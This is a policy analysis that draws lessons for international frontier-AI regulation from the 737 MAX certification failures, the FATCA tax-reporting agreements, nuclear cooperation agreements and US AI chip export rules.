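- On 11 March, China grounded the aircraft and Indonesia followed. The FAA told other authorities that it still considered the MAX airworthy.
- On 12 March, Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom stopped MAX flights. Several EU governments did the same before EASA suspended flights across the EU that evening.
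- On 13 March, Canada grounded the aircraft, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the two flights. The United States did so a few hours later.

The FAA had the best access to the design but was among the last to act. It was waiting for firm evidence of a common cause, a defensible engineering standard but a risky one for passengers. Foreign regulators could protect their own airspace without first proving the FAA wrong. Any AI agreement should preserve that power for each partner, even one that knows less about a model than the model's home regulator does.

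The FAA then asked foreign authorities to examine its work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and Europe (Bellamy, 2019). Its October 2019 report found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that these specialists knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the panel found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who made findings for the FAA.

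The FAA deserves credit for inviting this scrutiny, but it did so after 346 people had died. The joint audits and oversight boards were meant to give each authority confidence in the other beforehand. They could show that the FAA had a sound procedure for delegating work, but not whether its engineers understood a particular piece of software.

### Europe's separate conditions

In 2019 EASA set four conditions of its own for letting the MAX fly again, rather than simply following the FAA: EASA would approve Boeing's changes itself without delegating that to the FAA, it would carry out a broader review of the design, both crashes had to be sufficiently understood, and pilots had to be adequately trained. EASA also sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft.

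The FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020 and EASA on 27 January 2021. For those ten weeks, a modified MAX could carry passengers in Chicago but not in Frankfurt. The two agencies' requirements were largely the same by then, and both included new software that compares two sensors. EASA added a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. It also temporarily banned autopilot for certain high-precision landings. These differences are modest after nearly two years of work, which suggests that the European review was valuable mainly as an independent check of the whole repair.

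A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical software and penalizes their managers for interfering with staff who work on the agency's behalf. European regulators became slower to endorse some American certificates and pressed for further design changes, according to Telegraph India.

The two authorities kept the streamlined route for simple projects. In November 2020 the Board decided how involved the second authority should be in all Basic design changes, and restored a 5% cut in fees. Under the current procedures, which FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* dates to June 2025, certain safety topics disqualify a project from that route. EASA keeps a list of these topics for large aeroplanes and updates it as technology changes and as it learns from aircraft in service. Recent additions cover multicore processors and system safety.

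That is a sensible way to focus scarce engineers on the riskiest parts of a design. But EASA still has to find out that a project involves a listed topic, and it relies on the manufacturer and the FAA to describe the design accurately.

### The American threat to Canadian aircraft

Canada also became more careful after the crashes. Its regulator, Transport Canada, had practically rubber-stamped the MAX, according to John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University. He says in Narcity's *Fact File* that it now examines American designs very closely. This led to a long delay for four business jets from the American company Gulfstream. Gradek says that Transport Canada worried about fuel freezing in cold weather, whereas the FAA had granted an exemption that let Gulfstream fix the problem after certification.

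On 29 January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States was "decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump to ‘decertify’ Canadian aircraft amid Gulfstream dispute* (2026) reports that he also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft, and that it was not immediately clear how he would withdraw certification. Telegraph India reported that 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft were registered in the United States, and that the FAA did not appear to have the legal authority to revoke a certificate for economic reasons.

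The announcement did not ground any aircraft. According to Ryan, in *Transport Canada Validates Gulfstream G500, G600*, a White House official later said that the administration was not trying to decertify aircraft already in service. But Canada approved the first two Gulfstream models in mid-February and the other two, the G700 and G800, on 23 February. The FAA's own approval of the G700 and G800 was still conditional on Gulfstream proving by the end of the year that their fuel systems worked properly in icy conditions (Newsday, 2026).

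Whether the threat caused the approvals is disputed. The Canadian transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, said he does not interfere in certification (Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026)) and rejected suggestions of political pressure. Gradek thinks the threat changed Transport Canada's position. The timing supports him, because Transport Canada had resolved to stop deferring to the FAA, yet it completed a long safety review within weeks of the threat to Canada's largest aircraft maker. But EASA had certified the G800 the previous April, so Canada was not alone in finding it acceptable.

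The manufacturer, Bombardier, was soon in trouble again. After trade talks collapsed in August, Trump said he would ban its sales in the United States unless it built its aircraft there. The company has about 3,500 American employees and 2,800 American suppliers (CityNews' *A U.S. ban on Bombardier sales could 'massively' disrupt American aerospace* (2026)). On 19 October, Trump dropped the threat at an event in Wichita, Kansas, where Bombardier employs 1,500 people (The Canadian Press' *'We're not hurting them'* (2026)). American jobs seem to have protected the company better than any certification rule did.

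The engineers carried on as before. AVweb's *FAA Targets Head-Up Display Flaw in Bombardier Jets* describes an FAA proposal from late 2026 to adopt most of a Canadian safety directive for 734 business jets. The FAA also proposed to follow EASA on faulty landing gear in French-built Falcons. Regulators can evidently keep trusting each other's technical work despite considerable political hostility, though an actual decertification might have ended that trust. Airline officials warned that if the United States could withdraw certificates for economic reasons, other countries would gain a powerful weapon too.

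An AI agreement could say that only safety grounds justify withdrawing recognition, and require the regulator to publish its evidence. That would help in court, but it would do less for a small country whose businesses depend on American models, because the threat of withdrawal alone may be enough to make its evaluators rush.

### How much of this frontier AI has

Aviation regulators share standards more than AI regulators do. The American and European rules for large aeroplanes are very similar, and both authorities expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can often show by calculation that a design meets this limit. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of two independent sensors failing in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or one in ten billion.

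The result of the calculation depends on its assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would react correctly to a fault in MCAS within seconds. Partly for that reason, it did not class the fault as catastrophic, so it saw no need for another sensor. For frontier AI, there is no agreed figure for the acceptable chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, and nobody can derive such a figure from the model's parts. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

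Aviation regulators also have decades of accident data. Airlines operate more than 30 million flights a year, aircraft carry recorders, and investigators publish their findings. The record of AI incidents is short and patchy, and includes none of the worst outcomes that regulators fear. Collecting data could be easier for AI than for aviation, because a developer can log every request to a model on its own servers, and testers can repeat a dangerous scenario thousands of times without hurting anyone. But the developer holds those logs, and an open-weight model running on someone else's computer may not produce any that a regulator could see.

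An aircraft certificate covers a fixed design, and each aircraft has to conform to it. An AI model can meet that condition, because copies with the same parameters are identical and a regulator can verify them with a digital fingerprint. The product around the model changes much more, because developers alter its instructions, filters and tools, and they replace the model itself every few months.

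This makes the distinction between Basic and non-Basic changes hard to apply to AI. An aircraft engineer can usually explain why a new cabin light will not affect the rudder, but a model tester can't be nearly as sure that a little extra training has left a model's dangerous abilities or its safeguards unchanged. Until testers can tell, regulators would have to treat almost every new frontier model as non-Basic, which would remove most of the savings from relying on each other. The distinction was hard to draw even in aviation, where Boeing had presented MCAS as a minor addition to a familiar aircraft.

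Frontier AI has skilled engineers, but no authority licenses them. An aviation authority licenses pilots and mechanics and decides which people or companies may make findings on the authority's behalf. AI developers' staff test their employer's models without such authorisation, and no regulator can remove them from the role. Christoph's proposed accreditation scheme would be a start for outside evaluators. Licences do not prevent commercial pressure, as Boeing's staff found, but they give engineers a legal duty to someone other than their employer.

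The largest gap is that the United States has no AI regulator with the FAA's power to inspect a developer and withhold approval. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, but AI safety institutes mostly test models with the developers' consent. When EASA relied too much on the FAA, it could at least question, audit and eventually overrule that regulator. The EU could not sign an equivalent agreement on frontier models with the United States today, because no American agency issues safety certificates for the EU to recognise.

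## Bank accounts: American tax-reporting agreements made under threat of a penalty

The United States and the EU agreed on aircraft because each had planes to sell to the other. For bank accounts, the United States first threatened foreign banks with a penalty on their income, then offered their governments tax-reporting agreements, which more than a hundred governments accepted.

The United States taxes its citizens on their worldwide income even if they live abroad. But its tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), cannot order a bank in Vienna to reveal an American's account. In March 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which gave such banks a strong financial reason to do so.

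### What a bank stood to lose

The Act, as set out in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, requires a foreign financial institution to sign an agreement with the US Treasury and identify accounts held by Americans or by companies with substantial American owners. Every year the institution must report each holder's name, address and taxpayer number, along with the account number, the balance and the money that went in and out. Individuals with no more than $50,000 on deposit at a bank are exempt. If the institution does not comply, anyone paying it certain income from the United States, such as interest or dividends, must withhold 30% for the IRS.

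Suppose an Austrian bank owns $10 million of an American company's bonds, which pay 5% a year, or $500,000. If the bank has not complied with the Act, it receives $350,000 and the IRS gets $150,000. If the bank borrowed the $10 million at 4%, it also owes its lenders $400,000 in interest, so an expected profit of $100,000 becomes a loss of $50,000. A tax treaty might let the bank reclaim some of the $150,000 later, but few banks would want to rely on that.

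Congress also blocked the obvious ways to avoid the Act. A bank with no American customers still has to follow procedures to confirm that it has none. A banking group cannot move its American customers into a subsidiary that doesn't comply, because the duties cover every foreign financial institution in the group. The Act also provides for complying banks to withhold 30% from certain payments to banks that don't comply.

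### Why banks needed their governments

Some governments protested that their privacy laws barred banks from reporting directly to the American authorities, according to International Tax Review's *US opens FATCA implementation to the world*. Where local law forbids reporting, the Act requires the bank to ask the customer to waive that protection and to close the account if the customer refuses. A European bank could therefore break the law at home by reporting or lose money in the United States by not reporting.

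Banks needed their governments to change the law to solve this. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement with the United States in February 2012, and the US Treasury published a model agreement that July. According to the IRS's *FATCA information for governments*, the agreements "remove domestic legal impediments to compliance". The partner state makes the American reporting duty part of its own law in one of two ways.

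Under Model 1, the bank reports to its own government, which passes the data on to the United States. According to Belgium.be's *Informatienota FATCA*, banks, insurers and fund managers in Belgium identify their American customers and send each year's data to the finance ministry by 30 June of the following year. The ministry forwards the data to the IRS by 30 September.

Under Model 2, the bank reports directly to the IRS. The two governments exchange further information on request, according to Thomson Reuters' *Despite spending nearly $380 million, IRS's FATCA compliance efforts falter*.

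In return, the United States treats banks in the partner state as complying with the Act and no longer expects them to close the accounts of customers who refuse to cooperate. If a bank seriously neglects its duties, the IRS notifies the partner's authorities, who apply their own law. Under Model 1, the United States starts treating the bank as non-compliant only if the problem continues for 18 months. The penalty therefore falls only on that bank. This is a better design than the EU's treatment of Switzerland, where a whole industry lost market access because of a dispute between governments.

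In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* gave a total of 113 jurisdictions, although its table has 114 rows. Just over 100 of the agreements are in force. Only 14 jurisdictions chose Model 2, including Japan, Hong Kong and Switzerland. Switzerland has since signed a Model 1 agreement to replace its original one.

The Treasury treated agreements as effective before countries ratified them. Thailand's agreement entered into force in 2024, but the Treasury has treated it as effective since June 2014. China has had the same treatment for twelve years without signing its agreement. This provisional status protected banks from the penalty while parliaments were slow to ratify, but it also removed most of the pressure on governments to complete the agreements. An AI agreement could also grant provisional status if that status had an end date.

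### What the United States sends back

The Treasury offered partners a reciprocal version of Model 1 and a non-reciprocal one. Even the reciprocal version is unequal:

| Information | Partner state sends to the IRS | United States sends to the partner state |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder's name and address | Yes | Yes |
| Interest on deposits | Yes | Yes, for individuals |
| Dividends | Yes | Only from US sources |
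| Account balance | Yes | No |
| Proceeds from selling investments | Yes | No |
| People who control a company that holds an account | Yes | No |

A French resident who wants to hide money from the French tax authority can therefore set up a company and open an American account in its name. In the reciprocal agreements, the United States acknowledged the need for equivalent exchange of information and committed to supporting the necessary legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)* (2022) confirms that only Congress can authorise the collection of the missing data, including balances and beneficial owners (the people who really own a company). President Biden's budget for 2023 proposed full reciprocity, but Congress did not enact it.

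Congress has little to gain by acting, because the IRS receives its data either way and American banks benefit from foreign deposits. The Florida and Texas bankers' associations sued in 2013 over a much smaller rule, which required banks to report the interest they paid to foreign depositors, because they feared that customers would move their money elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service points out that partner states could pressure Congress by withholding tax from payments to American banks. But a country that did this alone would risk retaliation and might drive away investment.

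The United States has since moved further from reciprocity. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, was meant to create a national register of companies' owners, but the Treasury "severely curtailed" it, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. A government negotiating an exchange of AI incident reports would therefore do better to make its own duty to report depend on receiving equivalent reports than to accept a promise of future reciprocity.

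### Costs and results

The IRS has spent almost $683 million on the programme, according to *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA). American payers withheld over $4 billion from non-participating institutions for the tax years 2014 to 2022. At a rate of 30%, that corresponds to about $13 billion in payments over nine years, a tiny share of what foreign investors earn in the United States, so the threat clearly persuaded most banks to participate.

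The IRS has made much less use of the data. Individual taxpayers must also report their larger foreign holdings, so the IRS can compare their forms with the banks' reports. In its main campaign, for 2019 to 2021, the IRS found 405 people with very large foreign accounts who appeared not to have filed. It examined 12 of them and assessed penalties or extra tax on five, with the extra tax totaling $39.7 million. It sent letters to 241 others, 34 of whom amended their returns and reported nearly $1.4 million more in tax. The IRS blamed limited resources and competing priorities.

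TIGTA wanted the IRS to fine the people it had not examined, but errors in the data give some reason for caution. The 405 people supposedly had almost $6.2 trillion abroad, with nearly $6 trillion belonging to three of them. Nobody is that rich, so some of these figures must be wrong. The campaign had already discarded 447 of its original 1,609 cases because of faulty data, such as invalid taxpayer numbers. *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019), by Congress's audit office, GAO, had earlier found that the IRS struggled to match banks' reports with taxpayers.

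The IRS says it uses the data throughout its work and that the programme encourages people to comply voluntarily. This is plausible, but the IRS has no figures to prove it and refused to adopt the additional performance measures that TIGTA recommended. A study by de Simone, Lester and Markle, cited by the Congressional Research Service, offers some support. It found that the Act reduced investment into the United States from tax havens by 21% between 2012 and 2015. Some of that money probably belonged to Americans who had been investing at home through a foreign account.

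Some banks decided that American customers were no longer worth the extra work, and the Congressional Research Service reports evidence that ordinary US citizens overseas found it harder to get financial services. Companies that are responsible for checking their customers have an incentive to turn away anyone who is expensive to check. In AI, the customers turned away could be universities or small foreign laboratories rather than frontier developers.

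### The challenge in European courts

"Accidental Americans" are US citizens because they were born in the United States, but they have no other real connection to the country. In 2020, one of them and a Belgian association complained to Belgium's data protection authority about the transfer of his bank details. According to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026), the authority prohibited the transfers in May 2023, but the Brussels Court of Appeal annulled its decision that December for inadequate reasoning. In April 2025 the authority gave the finance ministry one year to bring the transfers into line with the GDPR. The ministry appealed again.

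The Brussels court then referred 13 questions to the EU Court of Justice. The Belgian Data Protection Authority welcomed the referral in *FATCA* (2025). Much depends on Article 96 of the GDPR, which preserves international agreements concluded before 24 May 2016 if they complied with the EU law of the time. Belgium signed its agreement in 2014. The Court will have to consider whether the agreement states its purposes precisely enough, and whether Belgium may send data on every American customer even when nothing suggests tax evasion. The agreement also sets no limit on how long the IRS can keep the data. The Court objected to a similar problem in the draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data, so the complainants have a serious case.

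France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted the opposite argument and upheld the French agreement in July 2019. The Brussels court was not convinced, partly because the EU Court of Justice had since restricted the indiscriminate collection of data for tax purposes. Campaigners applied to the Conseil d'État again on 19 August 2026, according to The American's *AAA Asks French Court To Suspend FATCA Data Transfers To USA* (2026).

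The Belgian ministry's deadline passed in April 2026 while the case was still before the EU Court of Justice. PPC Land expects a ruling in 2027 or 2028. If the complainants win, Belgium may have to choose between breaking EU law and exposing its banks to the 30% penalty. When a government signs an agreement under threat of a penalty, its own courts may still find that it had no right to sign.

### From bilateral agreements to a common standard

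By early 2013, several European governments were preparing to make their banks collect account data for the United States, and they wanted the same information from each other. The five that had negotiated the first model announced a pilot scheme that April. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, turned the idea into the Common Reporting Standard in 2014, and countries began exchanging account data under it in 2017.

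The standard is based largely on Model 1. Banks report to their own government, which passes the data to the customer's country of residence. Unlike the American system, it is generally reciprocal, does not depend on citizenship, and has no 30% penalty. A hundred countries would need 4,950 separate treaties (100 × 99 ÷ 2) to exchange data with one another, but a common text and data format let each country add partners easily.

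More than 100 countries have adopted the standard, but the United States has not. Joining would require the reciprocity that Congress has refused, and the IRS already gets most of the information it wants. A study by Ahrens and Bothner, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that the two systems together reduced evasion by 67%, but it could not separate their effects.

American pressure did much to get governments to accept a tax-reporting system that the United States then did not join. A group of governments could likewise begin with bilateral agreements on AI incident reports and merge them later, provided they used the same format from the start. Without a penalty as strong as the American one, they would still need to give other countries a reason to join.

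### Who could play the banks' part for AI?

The Act works because few banks can do without American payments, banks are easy to identify, and outsiders can check much of what they report. TIGTA counted more than 120,000 filings by foreign institutions for 2022, but each registered institution has an identification number that an American payer can look up before sending money.

No jurisdiction has as much power over frontier developers through payments as the United States has over foreign banks. The EU could make European customers withhold 30% of what they pay a developer that refuses inspection, so the developer would lose €300,000 on a €1 million contract. But the levy would not affect a model with no European revenue, and the developer might raise its prices or leave. The American government would probably retaliate too, since it threatened Canada with a 50% tariff over four business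 jets. The United States could use its own market or attach conditions to chip exports, but it does not want to extend these rules.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are the most promising intermediaries because they know who pays for the chips and for how long. A customer that rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, can perform at most about 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. A regulator could check that figure against bills and electricity use, but could not tell from the total whether the customer was training a new model or running an old one. A customer might also divide the work between providers to stay below a reporting limit. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar system in January 2024, under which American cloud companies would verify their foreign customers and report large training runs.

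The main difficulty is that the largest cloud companies have a financial interest in the developers they would report on. Google trains frontier models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. A bank, by contrast, has little reason to give up its American income to protect one customer's tax secrets. A developer with its own data centre could also avoid cloud providers.

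There are even fewer chip makers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, so they could report large sales fairly easily. But a buyer can resell the chips or move them to another country, and an ordinary sales record does not show what happens to them afterwards. Chip makers could help a regulator find large data centres, including those that developers own, but inspectors would have to check what was done with the chips after the sale.

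App stores have a narrower use. Apple and Google could refuse to distribute an app unless its developer had a valid certificate, and a regulator could check compliance by looking in the store. But the companies could not judge whether the model behind the app was safe. The developer could still offer the model through a website or sell it directly to businesses, and a model used only inside the developer's company would never appear in a store.

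Most of these cloud companies are American, so the US government has the most power over them, but it is also the least likely to make them report large training runs. The EU could require reports on such runs in the companies' European data centres, but developers could train elsewhere. Each partner state that adopted the same rule for its own data centres would leave developers fewer places to train without being reported. Regulators would then learn about some models before release, but they would need enough skilled staff to follow up the reports. The IRS has collected account reports for over a decade without having enough such staff.

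## AI chips and nuclear fuel: supply in return for safeguards

A withholding tax only affects companies that earn money in the country that imposes it. If a foreign project cannot start without a country's goods, that country has more direct leverage because it can set conditions before delivery. The United States has used this leverage in civil nuclear power since the 1950s. It also attaches conditions to AI chip exports, but almost none of the published ones concern the safety of the models that buyers train.

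### What a nuclear customer has to accept

Before an American company can export a reactor or its fuel, the US government needs a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, set out nine conditions for countries without nuclear weapons. The main ones are:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting that show whether material has gone missing, to all the country's civil nuclear activities. Safeguards on American supplies continue in perpetuity.
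- The country does not use the supplies for explosives or any other military purpose, and protects them against theft.
- It does not pass them on to anyone else without US consent.
- It gets US consent before enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel that came from the United States or passed through American equipment. Both processes can make reactor fuel, and both can make material for a bomb.
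- If it tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand its goods back, along with any plutonium or other special nuclear material made with them.

The agreement does not guarantee supply, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to license exports. Congress has 90 days of session to review each agreement and can block it by passing a law. Most agreements last 30 years.

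A supplier can give consent in advance instead of for each shipment. In 1988 the United States gave Japan 30 years' advance consent to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. India may reprocess American-supplied fuel, but only in new national facilities under IAEA safeguards, with procedures for American officials to inspect the facilities' physical security.

### The Emirati promise

The 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) goes further than the Act requires. The UAE promised not to enrich or reprocess any material on its territory, whoever supplied it. If the UAE breaks the promise, the United States can end cooperation and demand its goods back. Before the United States would license any exports, the UAE also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more power to look for undeclared activities.

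In return, the UAE could build a nuclear industry with American approval. It bought its reactors from South Korea, but it still needed American cooperation because the Korean design contained American technology. The UAE also gave up fairly little by promising not to enrich uranium, since it had no enrichment programme and had announced in 2008 that it did not want one.

The Obama administration presented the agreement as a possible model for the region, and a State Department spokesman called it "the gold standard". Other governments were less keen, and in December 2013 the administration decided not to require every partner to renounce enrichment. On enrichment, Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains only a statement in the preamble that the country intends to buy its fuel on the international market.

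Governments that refuse to give up enrichment usually argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and that they would otherwise depend on foreign fuel. They can also buy from other suppliers, and Vietnam had already chosen Russia to build its first plant. Saudi Arabia resisted the terms the UAE accepted for years, and Kerr and Nikitin's September 2026 list of partners does not include it. Concessions to the Saudis are awkward because a side agreement lets the UAE ask for equal terms if another Middle Eastern country gets a better deal.

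So a supplier can get a strict promise from a country that never planned to do what the promise forbids, but has much more trouble getting it from a country that wants to keep the option. The same would probably be true of AI. A country with no frontier developer might readily agree not to train the largest models without permission, while France would not.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, usually called the diffusion rule. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would keep the technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided".

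Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* summarises the three tiers of the US export rules. The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, and countries in the bottom tier could buy nothing. In the middle tier, a company could buy up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips without a licence. Larger purchases counted towards a cap of 50,000 chips per country, and a company that met strict security requirements could qualify for up to 320,000.

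Under the rule, a middle-tier government could double its country's cap to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with the United States. The rule expected it to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. This was the closest the United States has come to a standard bilateral bargain over chips, with a published reward that any eligible government could earn. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' parameters to keep them from adversaries. It did not require buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

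The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed.

### The Gulf deals

Country-by-country deals replaced the tiers. The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for technology cooperation that same month. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could receive chips with computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

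A supply of 35,000 AI chips is enough to build a frontier model. Even if each chip had a top speed of only 10^15 operations per second and ran at a quarter of that, together they would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 13 days.

The department said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not disclose them. People familiar with the deals told Bloomberg that the terms included measures to prevent diversion to foreign adversaries, but would not describe the security conditions on the chips. Microsoft, which had received an earlier approval for its own projects in the UAE, said only that its conditions were very strict.

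More is known about the politics. G42 had promised to divest from the Chinese technology company Huawei, and Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. The UAE had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, recent licences for the UAE also required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on the UAE's own. The site calculates that such terms double the price of the chips. That overstates the cost, because the investor also gets a data centre in Texas or New York.

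G42 says it will manage the chips under its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) describes the system as approved under Commerce Department guidelines. Outsiders cannot compare it with the nuclear conditions without knowing who audits it, what G42 must report and what happens if G42 breaks the terms. An unpublished agreement is also hard for another country to copy.

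In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE a better export status. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence, but everyone else in the country still needs one. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names eight American companies on the list, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Other companies can apply, and officials consider their compliance record as well as American security and foreign policy interests.

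G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list only until 6 April 2027. After that, they must apply for approval like anyone else unless they have become "U.S. companies". This is an unusual way to extend a country's rules abroad, because if the companies change their nationality, the United States gains direct authority over them and depends less on the Emirati government to supervise them.

### The rules in December 2026

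The export rules changed again on 19 November 2026. Until then, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), American exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in the US are exempt in those countries but must report monthly.

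The more ambitious change covers chips that never enter China. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres outside China, and the rule is meant to stop them from getting around the export ban this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

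That amount is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At a quarter of full speed, 750 chips would take about 20 months to perform 10^25 operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough to run a product or train a small model. It might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, though it would struggle to train one large model across them.

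The rule makes exporters responsible for finding out who the final customers are. If a data centre will not share enough information about its customers, the government presumes the exporter knew of the forbidden use (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The control can also apply to chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts serving restricted customers above the limit needs American authorisation, even if it bought its chips legitimately.

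This power may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had advised that providing computing power was not an export. The bureau had also asked Congress for a law to extend its authority. If a court decides that the bureau needed such a law, the United States would lose much of its control over what happens to chips after delivery.

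The published rules currently contain no general requirement for assurances from a buyer's government. A draft reported in March 2026 would have required them for clusters of 200,000 or more GB300 processors run by a single operator in one country. Smaller projects might have faced on-site inspections. The Commerce Department confirmed that it wanted to formalise its Middle Eastern approach, but there is no sign that it adopted the draft.

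Governments still come under pressure, because the Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. Shortly before the November rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. This requirement, announced without a treaty, may well be the kind of domestic law a supplier hopes to produce.

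Two other American initiatives are more cooperative. The American AI Exports Program, created by executive order in July 2025, offers government support to groups of companies that sell complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications abroad. Its main purpose is to spread American technology. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for chips and the minerals and energy behind them. Singapore and Israel both took part in the launch but still faced restrictions in November. Singapore became one of the five licence countries, and Holland & Knight note that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the easier of two authorisation routes.

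The United States has left China a way to buy some AI chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, an older chip than the GB300, case by case instead of presuming refusal. It limited the volume and required testing in the United States, while President Trump wanted 25% of the proceeds for the government. If the United States sells to its main rival for a share of the revenue, it will find it harder to persuade Malaysia that its restrictions are purely about security.

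### Control over buyers, not over models

The chip conditions resemble the nuclear ones in several ways, but they mostly govern who may use the chips and place very few limits on what approved users may do with them.

| Nuclear condition | Nearest published condition on chips | What a condition on model safety would add |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons or other military use | No export for some military uses, and limited access for companies from embargoed countries | No large training run without agreed safety measures |
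| Consent before passing material on | A licence for many re-exports and some changes of use | Consent before passing on a trained model's parameters |
| Consent before enrichment or reprocessing | None | Consent before training above a set size |
| Protection against theft | Required in the Gulf deals, with terms not public | Protection of the model as well as the chips |
| Inspection by an international agency | Checks by exporters and American officials | Access for independent model testers |
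| Return of goods and of material made with them | None | An end to use of a model trained in breach |

Security conditions have some value for safety. A thief who copies a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, so a well-guarded data centre protects the public. Keeping chips from an adversary may also slow its most dangerous projects. But G42 could keep every chip in Abu Dhabi, exclude all Chinese customers and invest heavily in Texas, and still train a model that helps its users make a biological weapon. The published terms would not require G42 to check for that ability before releasing the model.

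### What a safety clause would have to contain

The safety clause would have to require specific actions. A bare requirement that models be "safe" would be useless, because the two sides have no agreed measure of acceptable risk. The required actions could include notice before a large training run, evaluations at set stages, outside testing before release or internal deployment, and incident reports within a few days. The EU's Code of Practice could supply much of the wording.

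The clause would also have to bind the right company, because a data centre's owner, its tenant and the developer of a model may all be different. G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE for OpenAI, so duties placed only on G42 would not bind OpenAI, which knows most about the models. The owner could instead promise to rent large amounts of computing power only to developers that accept the conditions, and to cut off any that break them. The United States would then be using Emirati data centres to impose duties on OpenAI that federal law does not impose on it in Texas, which the present administration is unlikely to want.

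Negotiators could start with the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations or choose a higher one. The count should include later training as well as the first large run, or a developer could stop just below the limit and continue training the model under another name. A company can also train a model in one country and copy it to a data centre in another, so the clause should cover running a frontier model on the supplied chips, wherever the developer trained it.

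Asking the supplier to approve every training run would be slow, and developers would strongly object to describing each one to a foreign government. The advance consent given to Japan is a better pattern. The supplier could approve a type of training at a named data centre for a year, if the operator keeps certain records and testers keep their access. A run outside the approved type would need separate permission.

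The nuclear right of return raises the hardest drafting problem. The American right covers plutonium made in an American reactor, and the equivalent product of AI chips is a trained model. A clause could let the supplier demand that a developer stop using and delete any model it trained in breach of the agreement. But unlike plutonium, a model can be copied, so the developer could keep a copy after deleting the original. The right would have no practical effect if the developer had already published the model, because others could have copies.

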